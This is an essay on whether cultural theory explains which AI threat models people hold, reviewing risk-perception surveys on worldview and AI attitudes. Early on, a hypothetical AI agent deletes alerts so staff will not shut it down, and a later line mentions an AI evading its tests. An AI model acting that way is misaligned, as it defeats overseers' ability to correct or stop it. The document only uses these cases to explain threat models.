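# Do AI Threat Models Reflect the Social Position of the People Who Hold Them?

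## Cultural theory and the three kinds of AI threat model

Researchers, officials and campaigners who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which danger matters most. Some fear AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Others fear people who use AI to do harm. Still others fear the damage that competition, concentrated power and weak institutions could do even if every system worked and nobody meant any harm. Each worry rests on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm with AI, by what route, and to whom.

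People may disagree about AI threats partly because of their social position, meaning their employer, discipline, rank, funding, gender, class or country. Cultural theory makes a general case for this idea. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas laid its foundations in the 1960s with her work on taboo and pollution in tribal societies. She and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied it to modern technology in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people choose which dangers to worry about in ways that defend their form of social organisation.

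### Three threat models

The three kinds of threat model come, with one change, from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both worked on AI governance, thought these two categories missed a great deal and added a structural perspective.

An accident, in their usage, is any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The rogue-agent threat model is narrower and covers cases where an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might put an AI agent (a system that acts by itself over many steps) in charge of its computer network and score it on how long the network stays up. If the agent has learned in training that shutdowns lower its score, it might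 delete the alerts that would prompt staff to switch it off. Unlike the car, which crashed because it made a mistake, the agent would be competently pursuing a goal the company did not intend.

In the misuse threat model, people deliberately use AI to do damage. For example, fraudsters might generate a realistic video of a company director to trick staff into sending money.

In the structural threat model, AI can lead to harm even when nobody intends it and no system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the threatened state may fear losing its ability to strike back and may escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI.

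Some cases fit two kinds at once. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. These pressures make the death look structural. The case of the agent on the company network could also count as structural if its developers had skipped a safety test because a competitor was about to release a similar product. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, treats structural risk as overlapping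 with misuse and accidents.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace the difficulty to the length of the causal chain. People who speak of misuse or accidents usually focus on the last link, the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, and look for a single agent who could have prevented the harm by behaving better. People who take the structural view look further back, to incentives that would have left the risk much the same no matter who was operating the technology. Two observers can therefore agree on every fact of the Uber crash and still name different causes. They disagree about responsibility, which is the subject of Douglas and Wildavsky's argument.

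### From too many dangers to someone to blame

Douglas and Wildavsky started from the premise that most people cannot be aware of most dangers and nobody can calculate the total risk, yet everyone has to act as if they could. So people guard against some dangers and neglect others. In September 1982, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books retold one of their book's examples, about a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry and action.

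According to the theory, groups rather than lone individuals choose which risks to worry about. Douglas and Wildavsky make this point in the subtitle of a companion article, *How Can We Know the Risks We Face?* (1982), which is "Why Risk Selection Is a Social Process." *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) traces the idea back to Douglas's work on taboo. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that contact between women and cattle would make the cattle sicken and die. Cattle did sicken and die, and the belief explained this real danger in a way that kept men and women in separate roles. Another Hima rule required anyone who had eaten vegetables to fast for twelve hours before drinking milk, to protect the cows. Neighbouring farmers, who ate vegetables, could therefore never keep a cow, which left cattle-keeping to the herders.

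Blame connects the danger to the group's interests. Tansey and O'Riordan point out that bad water was a persistent danger in fourteenth-century Europe but became a political issue only when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Douglas wrote of the "forensic" uses of danger, in which people trace a misfortune to somebody's misconduct and the accusation upholds the rule that the misconduct broke. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that particular fears suit particular ways of life, since a group gains when its members see rule-breakers as dangerous and loses when they see its own typical conduct as dangerous. The second is that individuals gravitate towards the fears that suit the way of life they are committed to.

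Douglas and Wildavsky's main case was the American environmental movement of the 1960s and 1970s. A voluntary group is always close to falling apart. No member starts with authority over another, so members tend to adopt equality as a principle, which makes decisions hard. A great danger outside the group can hold it together, and the greater the danger, the stronger the bond. The threat of global, irreversible damage binds members most strongly. Douglas and Wildavsky thought this was why such groups were preoccupied in their daily lives with small probabilities of catastrophe, above all from nuclear power. Organisations with ranks and offices have other ways of keeping their members and fear other things. Douglas and Wildavsky compared the Amish and the Hutterites, two religious communities of Anabaptist origin. The Amish are egalitarian, choose their leaders by lot, and refuse radios and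 modern tools. The Hutterites give every person a fixed status, buy the best modern equipment, and send their sick to the best clinics.

That comparison is suggestive, because the two communities share a religious ancestry and differ in organisation, but it covers only two cases. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the theory "scanty and ill-tested" and complained that it left out an obvious distinction, since vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows ill, while most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Cultural theorists can answer that they never denied the hazards, and that they want to explain why some real hazards become political while others do not. That answer is fair, but it leaves open how much the size of the hazards alone would explain which ones become political.

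Kahan raises a different difficulty. Douglas and Wildavsky explained a group's beliefs by how those beliefs serve the group, and many social scientists now distrust explanations in which a group's needs cause what its members think. A fear of catastrophe may well help hold a movement together, but that does not show how any one member came to have it.

People who argue about AI have noticed that their categories imply judgments about blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that "accident" sounds like an accusation when a company has put a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He added that outside product launches the word tends to excuse people. "Structural", he thought, suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.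 If Shah is right, choosing a threat model is partly choosing whom to accuse, and cultural theorists would expect that choice to reflect social position.

### Grid, group and the four ways of life

Douglas sorted forms of social organisation along two dimensions. Group is the extent to which a person belongs to a bounded unit that shapes their choices. Grid is the extent to which rank and outside rules prescribe what the person may do. Tansey and O'Riordan relay a shorter version, in which group limits whom one deals with and grid limits how. *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (2016) sets out the four combinations of high and low values, which cultural theorists call ways of life: hierarchy (high grid, high group), egalitarianism (low grid, high group), individualism (low on both) and fatalism (high grid, low group). Thompson (1980), in *An Outline of the Cultural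 Theory of Risk*, added a fifth, the hermit who withdraws from other people's networks altogether, but most later writers use only the four.

Hierarchists belong to a bounded group with fixed ranks, such as an army or a civil service. They trust rules and regard nature as manageable within limits. They fear disorder, including dissidents, street crime, foreign enemies and any change in the structure of society. Thompson's planners and bureaucrats are cautiously optimistic about the distant future because they expect their organisation to be able to control it.

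Egalitarians belong to a close group that rejects rank, such as a commune or a protest movement. They see nature as fragile, like a ball balanced on an upturned cup, so they treat anything not proved safe as dangerous. They fear catastrophe and expect greedy, unequal institutions to cause it. Members of Thompson's sects are gloomy about the near future and believe there will be no long-term future without radical change now.

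Individualists have loose ties and few rules to obey. The usual example is a self-made manufacturer or a trader in a market. They picture nature as a ball resting safely at the bottom of a cup. They fear interference with enterprise and free choice, and tend to dismiss warnings about technology because heeding them would lead to restrictions on commerce.

Fatalists live under rules that other people make and have no group to support them. Nature seems capricious to them, so they see little point in singling out one danger, and they rarely take part in public arguments about risk.

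Adams (2016), in *Risk and Culture*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the 1982 book, finds these types in the British debate over compulsory seat belts. Hierarchists proposed the law. Individualists defended the freedom to take risks that endanger nobody else. Egalitarians showed little interest until they heard that the law might affect pedestrians and cyclists. Adams assigned these types after the event, which makes the good fit less impressive. But in 2002 he and Thompson forecast that egalitarians would tell Britain's workplace safety regulator it did too little and individualists would tell it that it did too much. More than a decade later, Adams judged the forecast robust, though one could predict complaints from both sides for many regulators without using cultural theory.

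The four types describe social settings, and a single organisation can contain several of them. The cultural theorist Stephen Rayner studied a hospital where surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture and the radiation protection officer in a hierarchical one. An AI company could similarly have a competitive research team and a rule-bound security office, in which case a person's employer would be a poor guide to their place on grid and group.

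### Social position or worldview?

Cultural theory has two versions, with different implications for AI. The original version explains people's views of risk by their social position. Johnson and Swedlow (2021), in *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis*, call it an institutional approach, in which patterns of social relations produce matching biases about which hazards are serious and how to manage them. Thompson described a loop in which people in a shared setting come to share an outlook, and the outlook helps keep the setting stable. Swedlow (2011), in *A Cultural Theory of Politics*, also allows for change, since adults who follow their culture's precepts and don't get the rewards it promised may come to doubt it.

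The later version starts from a person's worldview, meaning their values about how to organise society. Around 1990 Wildavsky and his student Karl Dake began to measure worldviews with attitude questions in public opinion surveys. Dake used a separate scale for each way of life. Kahan's approach, cultural cognition, replaces these with two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. It treats a worldview as a lasting disposition of the individual. This version has reached research on AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, presents Douglas and Wildavsky's theory as the claim that people's fears of different hazards vary together because they reflect underlying worldviews.

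Tansey and O'Riordan object that questionnaires of this kind turn four social settings into four types of personality. One of Dake's items for fatalism is "Cooperating with others rarely works." A person's answer shows their attitude, but not how often they meet colleagues or who can give them orders.

The versions of cultural theory predict different things when somebody changes jobs. A civil servant who leaves a ministry for an AI start-up should keep her fears if they depend on her worldview, but they should change within months or years if they depend on her setting. Douglas expected people to seek out similar settings throughout their lives, so that somebody from a hierarchical family would choose a hierarchical job. Rayner, however, thought that people might "flit like butterflies from context to context" and change their arguments as they went. To settle the question, Kahan proposes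 measuring the outlook that prevails in settings such as nuclear plants, universities and trading floors, then moving people between them at random to see whether their views of risk change. He knew of nobody who had tried this. A poll of people in their present jobs cannot replace the experiment, because they may have chosen workplaces that already suited them.

A correlation between worldview and AI threat model would therefore support only the later version of the theory. It would leave open whether a person's job, rank or funding was related to their threat model.

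### Predictions for AI

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about pollution and nuclear power. The last column of the table, which covers AI, is therefore inferred from what cultural theorists have written about what people in each way of life fear. No study appears to have tested this inference by measuring both people's way of life and which of the three threat models they choose.

| Way of life | Grid and group | Expected fear | Derived prediction for AI |
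|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High grid, high group | Disorder, crime, foreign enemies, loss of authority | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states; possibly rogue agents, as a failure of control |
| Egalitarian | Low grid, high group | Catastrophe caused by greedy and unequal institutions | Structural harm from corporate power and competition; possibly rogue agents, as a global catastrophe |
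| Individualist | Low grid, low group | Interference with enterprise and free choice | Doubt about all three threat models; fear of heavy regulation |
| Fatalist | High grid, low group | Misfortune that nobody can foresee or prevent | No settled threat model; little part in the debate |

The rogue-agent model is hard to place because it fits at least two ways of life. A hierarchist sees an AI system that ignores its instructions as a subordinate who has overstepped its role, and wants qualified people to supervise it better. An egalitarian can see the same system as a global, irreversible disaster that reckless companies are about to bring on everyone, much as the groups that Douglas and Wildavsky described saw nuclear power.

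This makes the theory harder to test. If a survey found that people who fear rogue agents work mostly in large, orderly institutions, a cultural theorist could explain it, but the theorist could also explain finding them mostly in small, leaderless campaigns. Only a finding that they are mostly individualists or fatalists would be hard to explain, and even there the predictions are loose. Kahan admits that he has never understood why high grid and low group should make anyone a fatalist. He assigns that combination to the American cowboy instead, a man who resents outside regulation and runs his own ranch by rank. Such a man would dismiss warnings about industry but might worry a good deal about deviants, which in the case of AI suggests a concern with misuse.

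The structural model is also ambiguous. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it, well-meaning people can together produce a terrible outcome without anyone in particular being at fault. An egalitarian who blames large AI companies for hoarding power is also worried about structure, but holds those companies responsible. Cultural theory suggests that egalitarians would favor the version that assigns blame. A questionnaire that offers only the word "structural" would not distinguish between the two.

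A fair test would ask people about blame and remedy as well as the event they fear, because a hierarchist and an egalitarian who both fear rogue agents should still disagree about who ought to be in charge. Researchers would have to write down which answers they expected from whom before collecting any data. They would also have to measure grid and group separately from beliefs about danger. Otherwise they could call a movement a sect because it predicts catastrophe and then explain the prediction by the fact that it is a sect, which is circular. Jonathan Gross and Rayner worked out independent indicators in 1985, such as the share of a person's time spent with the group and how often the group meets, but conceded that collecting them would be extremely difficult in practice.

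### Rival explanations of a link

Suppose someone does find a link, for instance that security officials favour the misuse model and machine learning engineers favour the rogue-agent model. That would be consistent with Douglas's original account, in which the social setting shapes the belief, but also with at least five other explanations.

Worldview is the one closest to hers. The officials may value order and authority wherever they work. If so, their values should predict their fears better than their job titles do.

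Material interest is a simpler explanation. In the energy disputes of the 1970s and early 1980s, each side suspected the other of it. The New York Review of Books noted that Chauncey Starr, who wrote a founding paper of risk analysis, was vice chairman of an electric power research institute financed by utility companies. Starr and his colleague Chris Whipple, in turn, wrote of the "vested interests" that opposed energy projects. An AI company's staff would have a financial reason to prefer threat models in which the danger comes from strangers who abuse the product. If this explains their views, those views should change when the source of their income changes, even if their colleagues and daily work stay the same.

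People's education could produce the same pattern with no money involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people who focus on misuse look for lessons from fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can heal or harm, while those who focus on accidents turn to machine learning scientists and engineers. They wanted to bring in social scientists and historians, who study bad outcomes that nobody intended. People may see the kind of failure they were taught to analyse. If so, people who studied the same discipline should agree even if they work for very different employers.

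Selection means that people enter a job or community because they already hold its beliefs. Socialisation, the process in Douglas's version, means that they acquire the beliefs after they arrive. A survey taken on a single day cannot distinguish the two, because that requires a record of what people believed before they joined. The AI safety community is an obvious place to look for such a record because it formed around a particular worry.

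Cultural theorists are most likely to overlook the explanation that some social positions give people better information about a danger. A 1978 British government report estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single accident at a gas plant on an island in the Thames would kill more than 1,500 people. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books cited the figure and asked whether anyone needed sociology to explain the fear. An engineer who has watched an AI system evade its tests, or an official who reads reports of AI-assisted fraud every morning, may hold a different threat model from other people because of what they have seen. In that case, the difference should shrink once everyone has the same evidence, and the link between position and belief would not be a sign of error.

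## Surveys of the public: how far worldview predicts fear of a technology

If people's threat models differ only because some have seen more of the evidence, then a person's values should be a poor predictor of what they fear. Survey researchers have tested this for older technologies since about 1990, and more recently for AI. Most test the later version of cultural theory, because a questionnaire can record a person's worldview in a few minutes but can hardly establish that person's position on grid and group.

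### Dake's scales

Dake wrote statements about society to match each way of life and asked people how far they agreed. One egalitarian statement was that the world needs a "fairness revolution" to make the distribution of goods more equal. An individualist statement was that in a fair system people with more ability should earn more. Researchers then check whether people's scores on the four scales correlate with the dangers they worry about.

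In a 1991 study, Dake asked people how concerned they were about 36 "societal issues", which he treated as hazards. According to Lord's doctoral thesis, *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Cardiff University, 2018), the answers broadly fitted the theory. Hierarchists worried more than others about a decline in moral values, egalitarians about nuclear energy, and individualists about federal overregulation. Worldview was also more closely associated with these concerns than personality or political orientation was.

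Some of these matches are more informative than others. People who want the government to leave them alone will naturally worry about overregulation, so a correlation between those two answers is nearly circular. But the statement about a fairness revolution has nothing to do with reactors, so the wording of the questions did not guarantee a link between wanting equality and fearing nuclear power.

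Dake's correlations were low even where they fitted the theory. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square, called the variance explained, is the share of the differences between people's answers that a predictor accounts for. If the correlation between egalitarianism and fear of nuclear power were 0.25, egalitarianism would account for about 6% of the differences in fear (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). The other 94% would come from other factors, including careless answers.

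A correlation of that size can still matter for groups. Suppose that half of a population is egalitarian and half of it fears nuclear power. With a correlation of 0.25, 62.5% of the egalitarians would fear it, compared with 37.5% of everyone else. That gap could be useful to a campaigner, but guesses about whether a particular person fears nuclear power, based on their worldview, would be wrong 37.5% of the time.

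### A test in Norwich

*Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) describes a more demanding British test. Interviewers went door to door in four Norwich neighbourhoods, from a council-built estate to an avenue of very large houses, and spent nearly an hour with each of 131 residents. About 30% of the households they approached took part. Residents answered an adapted version of Dake's questionnaire and rated thirteen dangers, including nuclear power, genetic engineering, mugging, terrorism and microwave ovens.

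Marris and colleagues had written down 25 predictions from cultural theory beforehand, and 18 held. For example, egalitarians gave high ratings to nuclear power and ozone depletion, and hierarchists to mugging and terrorism. Four results were the opposite of what was predicted. Cultural theorists had expected individualists to dread war because it disrupts trade and contracts, but the more individualist residents were less worried about it. Marris and colleagues suggest that residents were thinking of the war then going on in the Balkans, which hardly affected British business. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

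Of 260 correlations between worldviews and ratings, 77 were statistically significant, too many to be accidental, since chance alone would have produced about thirteen. The 260 overlap a good deal, because each resident rated every danger in five ways, and the ratings for deaths and for injuries were nearly identical. But the links were small. The largest correlation was 0.34, which explains about 11% of the variance, and cultural theory as a whole explained 14% at most. In a sample of 131 people, even a correlation of 0.17 is significant, though it explains only 3% of the variance.

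A rival approach, the psychometric paradigm, predicted risk ratings much better than worldview did. Psychologists developed it in the 1970s, and it has people rate each danger on qualities such as how much they dread it and whether it would harm future generations. Nine such qualities together explained as much as half of the variance in some risk ratings. However, the comparison favors the psychometric approach because dreading nuclear power is nearly the same as considering it risky, whereas opinions about rank and equality concern a separate subject.

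Worldview also correlated more often with how risky, environmentally harmful or unacceptable residents thought a danger was than with how many people they thought it killed or injured. Nearly everyone in Norwich rated nuclear power as risky, but they disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable. If AI is similar, people with different worldviews might agree on how likely an accident is and still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to run the risk.

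### How serious are the low numbers?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected to cultural theory mainly because it predicted so little. Among Swedish respondents, Dake's scales usually explained about 5% to 10% of the variance in perceived risk, which he thought far too little for a theory meant to account for who fears what and why. Later work mostly supports him. Lord cites a 2014 meta-analysis of seventeen studies of environmental risk, in which the average correlation was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. These correlations correspond to 4%, just under 2% and less than 1% of the variance.

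Defenders of the theory can reply that unreliable questionnaires understate real correlations. Random error reduces the measured correlation to the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a worldview scale had a reliability of 0.6 and a risk rating one of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.26 (0.40 × √0.42), and the variance explained would fall from 16% to about 7%. Sjöberg's figures may therefore be too low by half or more, though even the corrected figure would leave most of people's disagreement unexplained.

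Scores on Dake's hierarchy and individualism scales rose and fell together, although the theory treats the two as different ways of life. Marris and colleagues swapped items until they got four clusters that were more distinct and still matched the theory. This improved the scales but also biased them somewhat in the theory's favor. Even then, most residents agreed with several worldviews at once. Only eighteen of the 129 who completed the questions scored above the midpoint on just one worldview, and of those, fourteen were egalitarians and none were fatalists.

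Replications have been mixed in other ways too. Lord describes a larger French survey in which, as predicted, egalitarians again saw the most risk in technology and hierarchists saw the most in crime and terrorism. But individualism correlated with the perceived risk of only one of thirteen dangers, city crime.

### Kahan's scales and identity-protective cognition

Kahan's two scales avoid the mixed scores by design, since nobody can score high on both ends of the same scale. The individualism scale includes the item "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives," and the hierarchy scale includes one stating that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. This design leaves fatalism without a scale of its own, which critics have objected to.

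Kahan also proposed that people come to share their group's fears through identity-protective cognition, the tendency to accept or reject information in whatever way protects their standing among people who share their values. An ordinary person's opinion about nuclear waste has no effect on the waste, but they may lose the respect of friends and colleagues if they disagree with them about it. So they have more reason to agree with their group than to be right, and they may not notice that this is shaping their opinion.

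He and his colleagues applied the idea to a familiar pattern in American surveys, in which white men rate most dangers lower than everyone else does. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, published in 2007, the pattern came mainly from white men with hierarchical and individualist values. In the researchers' interpretation, these men discount the dangers of industry, commerce or gun ownership because they owe much of their status to those activities. Many white men with other values were as worried as everyone else.

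A second study found that Americans with opposing worldviews disagreed more about climate change the more science they understood. If better information explained differences in fear, they should have agreed more. The study, published by Kahan and colleagues in 2012, surveyed 1,540 American adults and tested their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. Overall, people who knew more science were very slightly less worried about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.05. But concern rose a little with knowledge and skill among egalitarian communitarians, while it fell among hierarchical individualists.

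This counts against the hope that education will settle arguments about risk, but it does not prove that people were protecting their identities. Those who know a lot of science also tend to follow politics, and they may have a better idea of what their own side thinks. They may also trust different experts and reason sensibly from what those experts tell them. And climate change had divided American politics for years by then, so the same pattern might not appear for a technology on which the political camps have not yet taken sides.

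### Politics, and an attempt to test cause

Kahan's item about government interference sounds like a political opinion, and many critics suspect that worldview scales simply measure political ideology. Lord tested this in Britain by checking what worldview still predicted after a statistical adjustment for left-right politics. He thought that scales written for Americans worked less well elsewhere, so he developed new ones, with nine items for hierarchy and six for individualism, and gave them to a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people. After the adjustment, the new scales still broadly predicted people's views of risk in the expected directions. If worldview shapes people's politics, as Wildavsky and Dake believed, the adjustment understates the effect of worldview by removing the part that works through politics.

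It is harder to establish whether worldview causes fear or fear causes worldview. People who want equality may come to fear what large companies do to the climate, but people who fear for the climate may also come to favour equality because they blame those companies. To find out, a researcher would have to change people's worldview and see whether their fears also change. Lord tried this with 594 people, using a technique from terror management theory, which holds that thinking about their own death makes people hold more tightly to cultural values. The experimental group thought about death and received a message in favour of equality. Everyone then completed the worldview scales and rated a set of risks.

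The two groups did not differ in worldview or in their views of risk. Because the message did not change worldviews, the experiment could not test whether changing them would alter views of risk. A cultural theorist could argue that worldviews are too deeply held for a short text to change. That would fit Kahan's view of worldview as a lasting disposition, but so far nobody can tell whether this explains the result or the message was too weak.

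An earlier pilot with just under a hundred students had already shown signs of this difficulty. One group read a text meant to make them more individualist, but their average individualism score fell slightly, from 3.63 to 3.45 on a six-point scale. The pilot had only a 13% chance of detecting a small effect, so its many null results mean little. Lord also included dangers that should have nothing to do with worldview, such as cancer, food poisoning and accidents at home, and individualism was more strongly related to those than to the environmental and social dangers it was supposed to predict.

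The older surveys therefore show a weak tendency for egalitarians to worry more about industrial technology than other people do, but nobody has shown that their values cause the worry.

### Americans and AI in 2021

Surveys about AI have so far measured whether people want AI to be used, whether they think it is good for humanity, or how much it worries them. None of the three studies below asked people to choose among rogue agents, misuse and structural harm. The studies can show whether worldview is related to attitudes to AI, which it would have to be before it could explain a choice of threat model.

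O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) make the most direct use of cultural theory in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. They treated the students as experts. Most of the students already worked in computing or another technical field, though only about 12% worked directly on AI.

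Both samples answered questions on individualism and egalitarianism adapted from Kahan's scales. The shorter version of those scales had proved unreliable in two small pilot surveys, apparently because people have trouble with negatively worded items, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues kept only four positively worded items for each value. They added two more values, general aversion to risk and what they called techno-skepticism. They asked about all four before mentioning AI, so that opinions about AI would not affect the answers. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and its regulation by government.

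To connect the answers, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a structural equation model, which turns a diagram of arrows into equations. The model treats each value as a hidden quantity that four answers measure imperfectly. Arrows run from the values, and from age, income, politics and so on, to perceived benefit and to support for use, management and regulation, and also from perceived benefit to support. A computer adjusts the strength of all the arrows together until the correlations they imply are as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers decide beforehand which way the arrows point, and a different diagram may fit the data equally well, so the model estimates how strong the influences would be if the diagram were right.

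They fitted the model to the public sample twice, once in full and once without the arrows from the four values. The table shows how much variance each version explained.

| Judgment about AI | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to oneself | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| Benefit to society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| Support for use | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Support for careful management | 23.5% | 9.0% |
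| Support for government regulation | 20.1% | 8.4% |

For every judgment except support for use, the values at least double the variance explained. They add little for support for use because people's sense of whether AI is beneficial already predicts it, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution with that row because of a technical fault in the model's fit. The increases, which look large beside Sjöberg's 5% to 10%, come from all four values together. One techno-skepticism item is "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who agree with that would naturally expect less good from AI. Individualism and egalitarianism, the two values from cultural theory, probably account for only part of the gain.

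The direction of the associations is a bigger problem for the theory. More individualist people saw more benefit to themselves in AI and supported it more, as one would expect. But more egalitarian people also tended to see more benefit and give more support, although egalitarians had been suspicious of many earlier technologies. A theorist who predicted in 2021 that egalitarians would be the ones to distrust AI would have been wrong. Among the public, more egalitarian people were also more favourable to AI weapons, while among the students they were less so. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that some people may expect automated systems to soften unfair hierarchies, and that campaigns against AI weapons had reached technologists but not the wider public. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither follows from cultural theory.

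Older and more conservative people fit the theory better. They were less keen on AI in general but more favourable than others to its use in predicting crime and in weapons, both tools for keeping order. Their view of AI seems to have depended on who would use it and against whom.

The students differed from the public on every value. On standardised scales, they were 0.53 points less individualist, 0.51 less techno-skeptical, 0.27 less averse to risk and 0.26 more egalitarian. They were also younger, richer and further to the left, and 81% of them were men. A difference between technologists' and other people's views of AI could therefore come from their values and backgrounds as easily as from their expertise. The survey took place at the end of the course, so it doesn't show whether the students arrived with these values or picked them up in technical work.

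The students also thought better of AI, rating its benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale. Material interest might explain this, since many of them could expect to earn a living from such technology. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that the students rated recommendation systems slightly lower than the public did, even though these systems, which choose what people see on social media and in online shops, make the industry a great deal of money. This is only weak evidence against self-interest, because few of the students worked on AI. The two samples had practically identical views on government regulation, where one might expect an industry's interests to show most clearly.

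The survey mentioned accidents, misuse and structural harms, but its results can't show which of the three people feared. Before rating each use of AI, people read a short description of its promise and its dangers. For self-driving cars the danger was "malfunctioning or being hacked", which combines an accident with a misuse. The dangers for weapons and work were structural: a reckless arms race for weapons, and unemployment and inequality for work. Someone who opposed AI weapons might have been thinking of the arms race or of a machine that picks the wrong target, but the survey recorded only their opposition.

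### Values and AI in 24 countries

Kahan's scales measure values that should matter according to a theory. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) instead grouped people based on the data. They used answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll on religion, family, politics and trust. The poll included one question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who gave an opinion either way, about 57% said good.

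Flanders and Nungsari grouped respondents into eleven profiles by their answers to questions other than the one about AI. They then looked at what the respondents in each profile thought of AI. Leaving the AI question out of the grouping keeps the comparison from being circular.

The profiles differed very little in their opinion of AI. Religious people with traditional views on family and sexual morality were the least favourable, with 49.1% calling AI good. Secular people with liberal views on private life and little confidence in institutions were the most favourable, at 62.2%. Among the other profiles, the more secular were not consistently more favourable. Three of the religious profiles were above 60%, while a very secular and cosmopolitan profile was at 54.1%. Profile membership explained 0.70% of the variance in opinion, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08, so more than 99%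 of the variance was among people with broadly similar values.

The exact profiles depend on technical choices, and other ways of grouping people put many of them in different profiles. When Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt the profiles with an equal number of people from each country, the range widened to between 50.5% and 67.6%, but the variance explained was still only about 1%. A stronger reservation is that none of the profiles corresponds to hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism or fatalism, so cultural theorists could fairly say that nobody has tested their theory on these data.

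Values still help predict opinions of AI, despite the small figure for profiles. Flanders and Nungsari trained a second model on 287 separate survey answers, and it predicted opinion moderately well. Given one person who thought AI good and one who thought it bad, it would identify the favourable one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best predictor by a wide margin was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better. Values such as trust in institutions or support for redistribution also helped, but differently for different people. Secular views were associated with approval of AI in one profile and, less certainly, with disapproval in another. Links like these partly cancel out in an average, and a single scale from egalitarian to hierarchical would miss them.

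Flanders and Nungsari connect the weak sorting to older research on public opinion, which found that people's views on separate issues correlate only when parties or social groups link those issues. AI touches work, surveillance, morality and national pride, and in most countries parties and social groups may not yet have told their members what to think of it. If so, identity-protective cognition would have little effect, since people cannot defend their group's position before the group has one.

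### What a general alarm leaves out

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* comes nearest to measuring separate fears. It uses a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, in which 5,255 American adults said how concerned they were about six things: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and loss of jobs. Impersonation and misuse of personal information fit the misuse threat model fairly well, and loss of jobs and human connection fit the structural one. None of the six involves an AI system with goals of its own.

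The study sorts people into four classes by their answers to these items and three others about excitement, trust and regulation. People in different classes mostly worry about the same things, but to different degrees. Members of the most alarmed class, 29% of the sample, mostly said they were "extremely concerned" about all six dangers. Members of the largest class, 43% of the sample, were typically "very concerned" about all six. The most alarmed people also tended to rate speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious than the least worried people did, which the study presents as evidence that worldviews underlie both kinds of concern.

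That inference is doubtful. The survey included questions about party and ideology but had no worldview scale, and an anxious temperament or a habit of choosing the highest rating would produce the same pattern. Douglas and Wildavsky also predicted nearly the opposite. On their account, people select which dangers to fear, so a hierarchist who dreads crime should be fairly relaxed about industry rather than alarmed by both.

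Political and demographic characteristics barely predicted which class people fell into. A model with ten such characteristics scored 0.025 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least worried class rather than the largest one. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be extremely alarmed. Once the model accounted for party, people who called themselves liberal were also slightly more likely to be extremely alarmed.

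Researchers could use the same kind of survey to measure something closer to threat models. They could subtract each person's average level of concern from each of that person's six answers to see which dangers worried them more than others, then compare those priorities with worldview. The survey would need a worldview scale and at least one question about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

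## Scientists on radiation, chemicals and nanotechnology

Most people in the public surveys knew little about the technologies they rated, but the argument about AI threats is largely among specialists. Researchers have surveyed or interviewed scientists who worked on earlier technologies, and their findings can help show whether specialists follow the evidence regardless of their employer or values.

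### Radiation

Rayner's 1986 hospital study comes closest to testing Douglas's original claim about social position. The competitive surgeons and the rule-bound radiation protection officer faced the same hazard in one hospital, and Rayner argued that their different views of it came from their different ways of working.

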